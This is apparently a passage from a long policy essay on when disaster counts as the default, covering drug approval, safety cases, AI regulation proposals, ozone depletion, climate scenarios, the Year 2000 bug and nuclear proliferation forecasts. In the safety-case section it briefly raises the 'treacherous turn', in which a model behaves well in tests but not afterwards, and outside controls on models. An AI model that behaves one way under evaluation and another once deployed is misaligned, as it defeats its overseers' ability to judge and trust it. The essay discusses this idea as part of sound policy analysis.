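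Requiring proof before sale also does harm. Some patients die waiting for a drug, and their deaths are harder to see than deaths caused by an unsafe one. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although others attributed part of the drop to other causes. Regulators accept this harm partly because they know that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they don't work or aren't safe enough. Failure is the default outcome for an untested drug, so regulators put the burden of proof on the developer.

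### Safety cases

When an operator can't run trials of a disaster, regulators often ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required one for every offshore installation. The operator writes the case and the regulator looks for gaps in it.

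*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make for a model's safety: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from incapability is the easiest to test, but it fails as models improve. Developers must then rely more on controls or trustworthiness, and if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of trustworthiness. A developer might be unable to show that a safe model is safe, and a strict regulator would then block it.

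A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a safety case. The official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They had treated safety as the default and looked for evidence to support it.

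### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants US law to place part of the burden of proving safety on AI developers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". The last measure comes closest to a burden of proof. Under it, authorities could block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, so the law would still address harm after the fact as well as in advance.

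Amodei doesn't claim that disaster is the default. He believes that the right choices can make the risk from AI very small, and rejects comparing AI to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of catastrophe. He also opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". On the same day, 30 November 2026, OpenAI made a similar proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. As quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, the company wants to require a demonstration that sufficient safeguards are in place before AI progresses past each successive capability threshold.

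David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large firms would use the rules to shut out small ones. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he argues that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small custom models can't. The article replies that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Sacks's objection would also be much weaker if the limits covered only the most capable models, whose developers already spend heavily on training.

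His other objection is delay. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying in August, before this proposal, that American agencies take years to approve drugs and aircraft, and that China would win if AI models had to wait in a similar queue. This is Sunstein's argument applied to AI, since the precaution might create a different danger. Amodei's answer is to slow China as well, by blocking its access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad.

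Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the risk assessments but doubts that they will have "teeth". A determined company could game its reports, he argues, and nobody has settled who decides whether they are good enough. He also wants Amodei to make a much better safety case for his belief that AI can be built safely, which is a fair demand because Amodei relies on that belief when he rejects a pause.

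### Where the view needs a default claim

Supporters of precaution are right that a government can restrain a technology without showing that disaster is more likely than not. But they need probabilities when the precaution carries the same danger as the technology. Suppose there is a 3% chance that people lose control of AI if American companies continue, and a 4% chance if they stop and less careful companies elsewhere take the lead. The worst case is the same either way, so maximin, which compares only worst cases, favors neither option. Neither does an argument that treats the loss as infinite. Stopping would be the better choice if it instead led to an international agreement that cut the chance to 1%. Disaster is not the default in any of these cases, but the decision depends on which estimates are correct.

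Supporters also have to choose which technologies must meet the burden, because companies introduce too many products for officials to demand proof of safety for all of them. Drugs have a long record of failures that justifies requiring proof, but superintelligent AI has no record. The case for singling out a technology without one has to rest on the claim that, by default, the ordinary response would probably fail to stop a disaster once it began, even if the disaster is unlikely to begin. The scientists who want to halt work on mirror life make a claim of this kind. The same claim can't be made about a faulty ladder, because the first few accidents lead to a recall.

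Sacks and Amodei disagree about whether to leave AI safety to developers. Sacks did so in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (September 2026), and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Amodei thinks voluntary commitments are not enough, because a single company that abandons them could endanger the public.

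## Which baseline is meant: the ozone layer and climate scenarios

The dispute between Sacks and Amodei resembles one among economists about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that thinned the ozone layer. Some countries began cutting CFCs before a treaty required it, so how large a disaster the treaty averted depends on how far those cuts would have gone without it. Climate scientists have argued over the RCP8.5 scenario, which many researchers treated as the future without climate policy, although its designers meant it as a worst case.

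### How CFCs destroy ozone

Manufacturers began making CFCs in the 1930s and sold them as refrigerants, aerosol propellants and solvents. The gases were cheap, and they were safe to use indoors because they hardly reacted with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower air broke them down, and over several years they drifted up to the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the intense ultraviolet light at that height would split CFC molecules and release chlorine atoms.

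Each chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and then gives it up to another oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. A related cycle runs much faster in the polar spring, because reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles free chlorine from stable compounds, and this forms the Antarctic ozone hole. Bromine, which comes from the halons in some fire extinguishers, destroys ozone in a similar way and is about 60 times as effective, atom for atom.

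### The world without a warning

To find out what the world had escaped, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated an atmosphere in which production of CFCs and similar gases had grown by 3% every year since 1974. By 2065, production is almost fifteen times its starting level. Their model has 55 layers reaching up to 80 kilometres and calculates chemistry, sunlight and winds together. Doing so matters because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone cools the air and changes the winds, and both changes affect how much more ozone is lost.

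The simulated atmosphere had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. An ozone hole also formed over the Arctic, and the Antarctic hole eventually lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere fell to almost zero within six years. Rising air had cooled that region enough for the ozone-destroying reactions of the polar spring to begin there, and the ozone loss then cooled it further.

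By 2065 the midsummer noon ultraviolet index would have exceeded 30 in the northern mid-latitudes, where a large share of humanity lives. Health agencies class 11 as extreme. Fair-skinned people would have begun to burn in about 5 minutes instead of 15, and DNA-damaging radiation would have risen by about 550%.

Newman and colleagues ran the same assumptions through a simpler model, built differently, and found very similar losses after 2000. Both models left things out. The main one took its sea temperatures from separate climate simulations, which did not include the warming that the extra CFCs would have caused. It also could not show whether stronger ultraviolet light near the ground would have helped remove some of the gases. These gaps affect the details, but the assumed growth of 3% a year matters more.

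### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

The 3% figure is cautious in one respect, since CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974. But the simulation also assumes that nobody ever heard Molina and Rowland's warning. In fact, American consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, when the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2011). The US government then banned CFCs as aerosol propellants without waiting for other countries.

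The simulation therefore estimates what would have happened with no warning, no consumer response and no regulation. Newman and colleagues describe it as a baseline for judging international agreements, but using it that way also gives the agreements credit for everything people had already done on their own.

The main agreement is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later strengthened it with five amendments that ended most production worldwide. Before these amendments, it was possible to argue that the treaty had changed very little. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested whether the cuts of the late 1980s looked like cooperation. If each government does what is best for its own country, given what the others are doing, economic theory predicts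 that cuts will rise almost in proportion to national income, and the paper found roughly this pattern. An earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), had suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

The US government's estimates make this plausible. Sunstein quotes an official estimate that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Making the same cuts alone would have cost the same and brought benefits of $1,373 billion, still about 65 times the cost. A government that believed those figures had reason to act whatever other countries did. But more than 60% of the benefit depended on other countries, and France, Italy and the United Kingdom wanted to wait for more evidence.

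In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, the economist Ulrich Wagner (2009) disputed the data behind the claim of voluntary cuts. Many of the emission figures were a research institute's estimates, used where countries had reported nothing, and Wagner found that they overstated the cuts. The way the institute made these estimates also seemed to create the link with income. When Wagner repeated the test with figures that governments had reported to the United Nations, the link disappeared.

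Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time could respond only to the figures they had. They added that the reported figures might mislead too, because large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes. Their first point is a fair defence of a study about how governments make decisions, but estimating how much CFC would have entered the air without a treaty requires knowing what countries really emitted. The timing also counts against Murdoch and Sandler, because governments had agreed in 1985 to keep negotiating about ozone, so some of the cuts of the late 1980s may have anticipated a treaty.

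A more useful baseline for judging the treaty would include the warning and what countries did about it on their own. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to construct one from data on about 30 countries between 1976 and 1988, when governments knew of the danger but had no treaty limiting CFCs. CFC production per person rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 a head in 1986 prices, and then fell. Most people lived in countries far below that level. Extending the pattern forward, they estimated that production would have tripled over the next fifty years without the Protocol.

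Tripling in fifty years is growth of about 2.2% a year. So even after allowing for unilateral action, they expected production to grow nearly as fast as in the simulation by Newman and colleagues, though starting later. The rich countries' cuts would have slowed the damage, but growth elsewhere would eventually have outweighed those cuts.

However, the estimate of a threefold rise depends on a stable relation between income and CFC production, and Longden (2014) found no evidence of one after correcting for biased estimates and for policy effort. In that analysis, successful cuts were associated with determined policy rather than with rising income alone. This weakens the estimate, but it does not support the idea that the problem would have solved itself. The treaty also included measures that no country would have taken alone. Poorer countries had an extra ten years before their cuts began,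 and richer ones paid into a fund, initially of $240 million, to help them.

### Why the chemistry made the claim strong

Nobody can say how fast CFC production would have grown, but slower growth would mostly have delayed the ozone loss, because total ozone in the simulation fell roughly in a straight line as chlorine rose. Newman and colleagues also point out that their simulation covers a wide range of chlorine levels from which readers can choose.

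To estimate the delay roughly, suppose the gases last about 75 years in the air on average, between the lifetimes of the two most common CFCs. If production had grown by 1% a year from 1974 instead of 3%, the amount in the air would have reached the simulation's 2020 level in the early 2050s. With no growth, the gases would have kept building up for more than a century and levelled off slightly below that amount, with an ozone loss of around 15%. Large losses were therefore the default on every baseline except one in which most producers cut back deeply and permanently.

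The ozone warning also met the other conditions for a default claim. Chemists could test each step of the mechanism in a laboratory and then look for its products in the stratosphere. The harm required only that people keep buying refrigerators and spray cans, without any accident or malice. Waiting to see the damage would have been a poor strategy, because CFCs take years to reach the upper stratosphere and decades to leave it. Chlorine there peaked around 2002, after industrial countries had stopped making the main CFCs, and Sunstein cites an estimate that the ozone layer will not return to its natural level until about 2050.

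The least certain part of the claim is that the ordinary response would not have been enough. American companies had made good progress on substitutes by 1986, before the treaty, and replacing CFCs turned out to cost even less than the official estimate, so cheap substitutes might have spread without a treaty. But producers had little reason to develop them while CFCs remained legal and cheap, and the threat of regulation was probably part of why they did.

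### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers can also check the mechanism of warming step by step: carbon dioxide (CO₂) traps heat and stays in the air for a very long time. But their best-known high-emissions scenario was a poor guide to the default outcome because of its assumptions about coal.

RCP8.5 dates from 2011 and was one of four "representative concentration pathways" that researchers prepared so that climate models could use the same inputs. The number is the extra energy that the Earth would be taking in by 2100, in watts per square metre of its surface. The researchers first chose four levels, from 2.6 to 8.5, and modelling teams then looked for a combination of population, economic growth and energy use that would reach each one. To reach 8.5, they assumed a large population, no climate policy and a fivefold rise in coal use, with factories turning coal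 into liquid fuel as oil ran short. Yearly CO₂ emissions would triple by 2100 in this scenario.

At the time this didn't seem absurd, because global emissions had risen by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50% (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario*). But about 90% of the published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions than RCP8.5. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the four pathways, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome" and describes it as a low-probability, high-risk scenario.

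Many researchers nevertheless called it "business as usual". In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The modellers' vocabulary probably made the mistake easier. They call any scenario without climate policy a baseline, and RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways they had built as a baseline. Researchers comparing worlds with and without climate policy would naturally use RCP8.5, and could then describe one possible future without policy as the only one. Actual emissions also followed RCP8.5 fairly closely until the early 2010s.

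Critics objected for years to presenting the worst case as "business as usual." In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that a fivefold increase in coal use was exceptionally unlikely. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, accused climate science of failing to correct itself. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather argued in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and he later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the complaint about "business as usual" was reasonable.

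### The new scenarios

The scenarios for the next round of climate models appeared in April 2026. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. They call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is not negligible, and they admit that this is a subjective judgement.

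They also changed the baselines. The new set has no scenario without climate policy. Its High scenario assumes that governments abandon existing policies and that progress in clean energy slows. The Medium scenario keeps policies as they stood in 2025 and excludes promises governments have not yet acted on. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that the High scenario is not "business-as-usual" and the Medium scenario is not the most likely outcome.

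The final emissions data followed in September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so differences in warming come only from differences in emissions. The warming figures are medians relative to 1850–1900, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Scenario | Response it assumes | CO₂ in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
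|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | No climate policy | 126 | about 7,600 | 4.6 (3.5–6.2) |
| High | Governments abandon present policies | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Strong cuts begin after 2040 | −9 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Very low | Rapid cuts begin now | −6 | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

A negative figure means people remove more CO₂ from the air than they emit. Emissions today are around 40 billion tonnes a year. Even in the High scenario they rise by little more than a third, whereas in SSP5-8.5 they tripled. RCP8.5 reaches 4.9°C in the same model. The lowest scenarios have moved up slightly, because emissions did not start falling in 2020 as they did in the old ones, and the world will now almost certainly pass 1.5°C.

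President Trump responded in May 2026 by announcing that the United Nations' "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC neither designs scenarios nor decides when to drop them. The projections were conditional on people burning a great deal more coal, and nobody had refuted them. The change is embarrassing only for people who had used RCP8.5 as a forecast.

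### Was it ever likely?

One explanation for the change is that people averted the worst case. Chris Smith, who worked on the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not an implausible future in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". The University of Melbourne's *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* describes the scenario's retirement as a sign of progress, and the European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) attributes it to real progress in climate action.

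The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. rejects this account. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he writes that his son grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16, a trend that would have made him nine feet tall at 28. A doctor advised a good diet and plenty of rest, and the son stopped growing at six feet two. It would be silly to credit the doctor with preventing a nine-foot man. That mistake is the reverse of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a real danger look as if it was never serious.

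Pielke gives three reasons why RCP8.5 was implausible from the start:

- It needed about five times the world's proven coal reserves, and the model behind it set no geological limit on how much coal people could dig up.
- It needed a huge industry turning coal into liquid fuel to replace oil.
- It needed the cost of solar panels to fall more slowly than before, when it had already been falling for decades. Pielke therefore sees cheap solar power as the continuation of an old trend and not as a surprise that rescued the world.

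The argument about reserves is less decisive than it sounds, because reserves include only the deposits that companies can extract at present prices with present technology. They grow when prices rise or technology improves. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their High scenario would use far more fossil fuel than today's reserves, though less than the estimated total in the ground. Pielke objects to the scenario because it would use more than today's reserves.

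His point about solar power is stronger, but it doesn't show that policy was irrelevant. Hausfather and colleagues explain that public money helped bring costs down over decades, through American government research in the 1970s, subsidies in Germany and Japan in the 1990s and 2000s, and later enormous Chinese investment. The American research was largely a reaction to oil shortages, so it belongs with the ordinary response. Germany's subsidies were closer to a specific countermeasure. A baseline without climate policy would therefore keep the American research and remove at least some of the subsidies, and nobody knows how expensive solar panels would then be.

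Hausfather and colleagues accept that the true baseline is unknowable, but they estimate it by averaging all the published scenarios without climate policy instead of using RCP8.5. That average gives about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 2.8°C under current policies, which suggests that policy and technology have reduced projected warming by roughly 0.7°C. The gap between RCP8.5's successor and the current-policy scenario is about 1.7°C, so around 40% of the apparent improvement would be real. The remaining 1°C comes from starting with an improbable baseline.

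This estimate could be too low or too high. Hausfather and colleagues think their collection of scenarios slightly understates where the world was heading in 2011, because modellers produced many of them later, when clean energy had become cheaper. Pielke argues that all the scenarios of that period shared a mistaken belief in a return to coal, which would make their average too high. There is also no reason to expect the average of published scenarios to be the most probable future, because modellers choose their assumptions to explore possibilities, and an assumption doesn't become ten times as likely because ten teams share it. For the same reason, RCP8.5's place at the 90th percentile doesn't mean that it had a 10% chance of happening.

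Some independent evidence supports an improvement of about this size. In 2015 the research group Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C of warming under the policies of the time, and by 2026 its projection had fallen to 2.6°C. Both figures use existing policies as the baseline, so the comparison does not depend on RCP8.5 or another hypothetical baseline. But it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to policy and how much cheaper technology would have achieved anyway.

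Much of the dispute is therefore about how much credit policy deserves. Hardly anyone now argues that RCP8.5 was the default, even for a world without climate policy. The available evidence suggests that around 3.5°C of warming was a better estimate for that world, and McSweeney and colleagues note that the United Nations has described even 2.5–3°C as catastrophic. By that standard, catastrophe was the default without climate policy and remains the default under present policies, but if the word is reserved for the world of RCP8.5, catastrophe was never the default.

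### Warming above 4°C remains possible

The new scenarios lower the most likely temperature but do not rule out high ones, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to CO₂. In Hausfather's calculations, the Medium scenario has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150. Under the High scenario, the chance of reaching 4°C by 2150 is about 60%, and the chance of passing 5°C is roughly 20%. The modellers' explainer, IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, also states that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100. After 2100, the High scenario eventually reaches the temperatures of the old extreme scenarios, but later than they did. Warming continues as long as net CO₂ emissions stay above zero, so, as with ozone, it is safer to make a default claim about the direction of change than about its speed.

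These percentages are all conditional on a scenario. To turn them into a forecast, someone would have to say how likely each scenario is, which van Vuuren and colleagues decline to do because the judgements involved are too contested. Suppose there is a 20% chance of the High scenario, a 50% chance of the Medium one and a 30% chance of something lower, in which passing 4°C is practically impossible. The chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is then

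0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.245.

With chances of 5%, 25% and 70% instead, it falls to about 9%, although the physics is the same.

The scenarios also leave out how people would respond to the damage from warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the modellers to ignore harm to farms, economies and ecosystems, mainly so that other researchers could estimate it without counting it twice. In the High scenario, people therefore go on burning fossil fuels for a century as if the warming did no harm. But heat and flooding might make governments act, or might leave them too poor and divided to do so. The High-to-low scenario allows for the more hopeful possibility, in which emissions fall steeply in the second half of the century and reach net zero by 2100. Even then, median warming in 2100 is 2.8°C, almost the same as if policies had stayed as they were in 2025.

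## How past warnings turned out: the Year 2000 bug and nuclear proliferation

Some older warnings, unlike the climate scenarios for 2100, can already be compared with what happened. In the late 1990s many people expected computers to fail at the start of 2000, and in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Computers mostly kept working, and nuclear weapons spread more slowly than Kennedy had feared. But people had spent years trying to prevent both disasters, so the good outcomes don't by themselves show whether the warnings were exaggerated or had helped prevent the disasters.

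### The fault in the computers

Early computers had little storage, so programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. Most assumed that somebody would replace their programs before the century ended, but many programs stayed in use. A computer that read 00 as 1900 would make errors when it compared dates on either side of the new year. In 2000, it would calculate the age of a loan made in 1995 as 0 − 95 = −95 years instead of five.

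In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin describes how a plausible claim about old accounting programs on large computers grew to cover personal computers, and then lifts, vehicles, safes and anything else with a chip in it. An article in The Conversation lists fears that power grids, telephone networks and oil rigs would stop, that hospital systems would prescribe the wrong drugs, and that each failure would set off others. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's response, said shortly after 1 January 2000 that experts had convinced him "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody did more than they had already done by early 1998.

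Programmers rewrote dates with four-digit years in systems that had room for them. In other systems, they sometimes had the software read 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s, which only postponed the problem. If the fault was in a chip, engineers had to replace the hardware. The Conversation puts the worldwide cost at about $300 billion, and Quiggin cites a figure as high as $500 billion, but all such totals are rough. Quiggin suspects that Australia's official national estimate of A$12 billion was too high, because the federal government budgeted only A$544 million even though it prepared more systematically than most organisations.

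The failures that did occur were mostly nuisances. According to a list in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, British newborns received birth certificates for 1900, some banks charged customers for the same purchase once a day, and an automated New Zealand radio station kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because 99 is greater than 00. More seriously, a faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for almost three hours and with only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days afterwards.

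### What happened where people did little

Some governments and firms prepared for the Year 2000 bug far more than others, which allows a rough comparison of how they fared. Italy's official committee on the bug first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In November, Taskforce 2000, a British body that promoted repairs, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The US and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, and partly carried them out. None of these countries suffered serious failures. Most of America's 23 million small businesses also avoided serious failures, though many had told surveys that they weren't ready.

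Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on the Year 2000 bug was wasted. He accepts that the fault was real and that a few systems, such as aircraft navigation, had to work without interruption. For everything else he would have preferred "fix on failure", the usual practice of waiting for software to break and then repairing it.

Quiggin also argues that governments could have known this by mid-1999. Many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year, and the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur during 1999, which implies slightly less than twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. But luck could also produce a zero. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing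 none. Assuming that Gartner's proportion was right and that failures were independent, the lack of critical failures in 1999 therefore made more than about six in 2000 unlikely. People who feared a cascade would have rejected the assumption of independence.

In *Y2K aftermath* (2000), Robin Guenier, the director of Taskforce 2000, answered the sceptics by arguing that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. This is a fair explanation for many countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that countries with older machines should have suffered most, since the fault was most common in old programs.

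Guenier also disputes that Italy and Spain did so little. Their governments campaigned less in public, but their large companies treated the bug as a global problem and worked on it. Quiggin reports that Italy repaired only critical systems. If so, Italy followed something close to the policy Quiggin recommends, and we can't tell from its experience what would have happened to a rich country that did nothing.

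Another reply is that the countries that prepared also protected those that didn't. The Conversation points out that software companies sent their repairs worldwide, and Guenier says the leading countries had good reason to help those that were behind. Quiggin finds this hard to reconcile with the official account, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia shouldn't have waited for American repairs, as Italy did. Perhaps it could have, but not every country could wait, because somebody had to write the repairs.

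Many firms also fixed their systems without telling anyone. Before 2000, more than 70% of companies in American surveys said the bug had already caused them trouble, and the public had heard about almost none of it. Small firms could write invoices by hand while someone repaired the computer. The fault was widespread, but these facts support Quiggin's view that most organisations could safely wait for it to appear and then fix it.

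Guenier's last argument is that those who did little were lucky, like an uninsured homeowner whose house doesn't burn down. One such case proves nothing, but if hardly any of a million uninsured houses burn in a year, fires must be rare. Similarly, if ten unprepared countries had each had an independent one-in-three chance of serious disruption, the chance of all ten escaping would have been (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. Guenier concedes that the outcome was unusually smooth for large computer projects, and that companies may have spent too much.

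Comparing Italy with Australia, which spent more on Year 2000 repairs, can show the effect of the extra spending, but not how much harm all the repairs prevented. Suppose the bug would have done 100 units of damage if nobody had repaired anything, 10 if people had repaired only critical systems, and 9 if they had repaired everything. The comparison could reveal the difference between 10 and 9, but not the 100, because companies and governments in both countries worked on their critical systems.

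Koskinen's warning therefore remains untested. It also assumes that organisations would not have repaired their programs on their own, which is unlikely, since a bank whose programs start to miscalculate interest will fix them with or without a government campaign. With only these ordinary repairs, some organisations would most probably have had a difficult few months, and some of those would have paid heavily for rushed work.

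### The preparedness paradox

The debate about the bug is a standard example of the preparedness paradox. Another is that after engineers build a levee, the lack of floods can persuade people that the land behind it is safe to build houses on. According to The Conversation, climate sceptics and opponents of vaccination now cite the bug as evidence that experts can't be trusted.

Where people had repaired everything, January 2000 was likely to pass quietly whether the Year 2000 bug was dangerous or trivial, so a quiet January there is almost no evidence either way. The evidence has to come from unprepared places, where a quiet January would be surprising if the bug was dangerous.

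The paradox also gives forecasters an excuse, because they can claim that prevention worked whenever a disaster they predicted doesn't happen. Quiggin argues that officials knew this before the date. They would have been blamed for any breakdown if they had recommended waiting, but could take credit for a quiet new year if they had recommended repairing everything. He thinks the threat of lawsuits strengthened this incentive and helps explain why the English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily, reacted most strongly. To counter this, he suggests that institutions appoint official sceptics, like the "devil's advocate" who once argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church.

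A claim that prevention worked needs its own evidence. The Conversation cites code reviews and rehearsals as evidence that the impact would have been much worse without repairs. These are good evidence of faults, but a faulty date in a program can cause anything from a misprint to a shutdown, and few people tried to trace the consequences. A National Academies study of the US Air Force's preparations found surprisingly little analysis of the bug after January 2000, and suggested that many people had lost interest because they now considered it a hoax. The study does mention one later finding, that companies that had invested heavily in computing before 2000 were better placed to sell online afterwards, so some of the money was useful even if the bug was not very dangerous.

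Researchers will have another chance to study a date bug in January 2038, when systems that count the seconds since 1970 in 32 bits will run out of numbers. They could learn much more from it if they recorded beforehand which organisations had repaired which systems.

### Kennedy's warning

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He also raised the possibility that a president in the 1970s would face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. He was warning of what might happen if the talks failed, not predicting the most likely outcome.

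By 1975 China had joined the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France as a nuclear power. India had exploded a device in 1974 that it described as peaceful, and most experts believe that Israel already had weapons, so there were six or seven nuclear states at most. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) lists nine, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Snow predicted in 1960 that some bombs would go off within ten years, but none did outside tests.

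### Why the forecasts were too high

Kennedy took his figures from a secret memorandum that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. Peter Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces the memorandum's estimates. McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually did, though only China and probably Israel had done so by 1973.

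Eight more countries would bring the total from four to twelve. To reach Kennedy's higher numbers, still more countries would have to follow. McNamara expected this because the weapons might fall to between a half and a fifth of their current cost. The memorandum also rated each country's motivation separately from its ability to build a bomb. The table gives these ratings for the countries with a definite time estimate, except France, which had already tested.

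| Country | Years to a first test, as estimated in 1963 | Motivation, as estimated in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No weapons |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built weapons without declaring them |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No weapons |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974, declared weapons in 1998 |
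| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No weapons |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No weapons |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No weapons |
| Brazil | Over 10 | Low | No weapons |

Canada could have tested a nuclear weapon sooner than any country except China, but it had almost no wish to. Counting only the countries with at least moderate motivation would have added China, Israel, Egypt and West Germany to the four existing nuclear powers, for a forecast of eight. That is close to today's nine, but partly by luck. Egypt and West Germany never built a bomb, India did despite its low motivation rating, and Pakistan and North Korea weren't on the memorandum's list.

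In *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Moeed Yusuf surveyed six decades of forecasts and found that they were far too pessimistic overall, and that independent experts did worse than intelligence agencies. A common mistake was to treat technology as the main cause of proliferation, which led early forecasters to expect rich industrial countries to build bombs because they could. Capability is easier to judge than intentions because reactors and factories are hard to hide, whereas a government may conceal its intentions, change them after an election, or not yet have decided.

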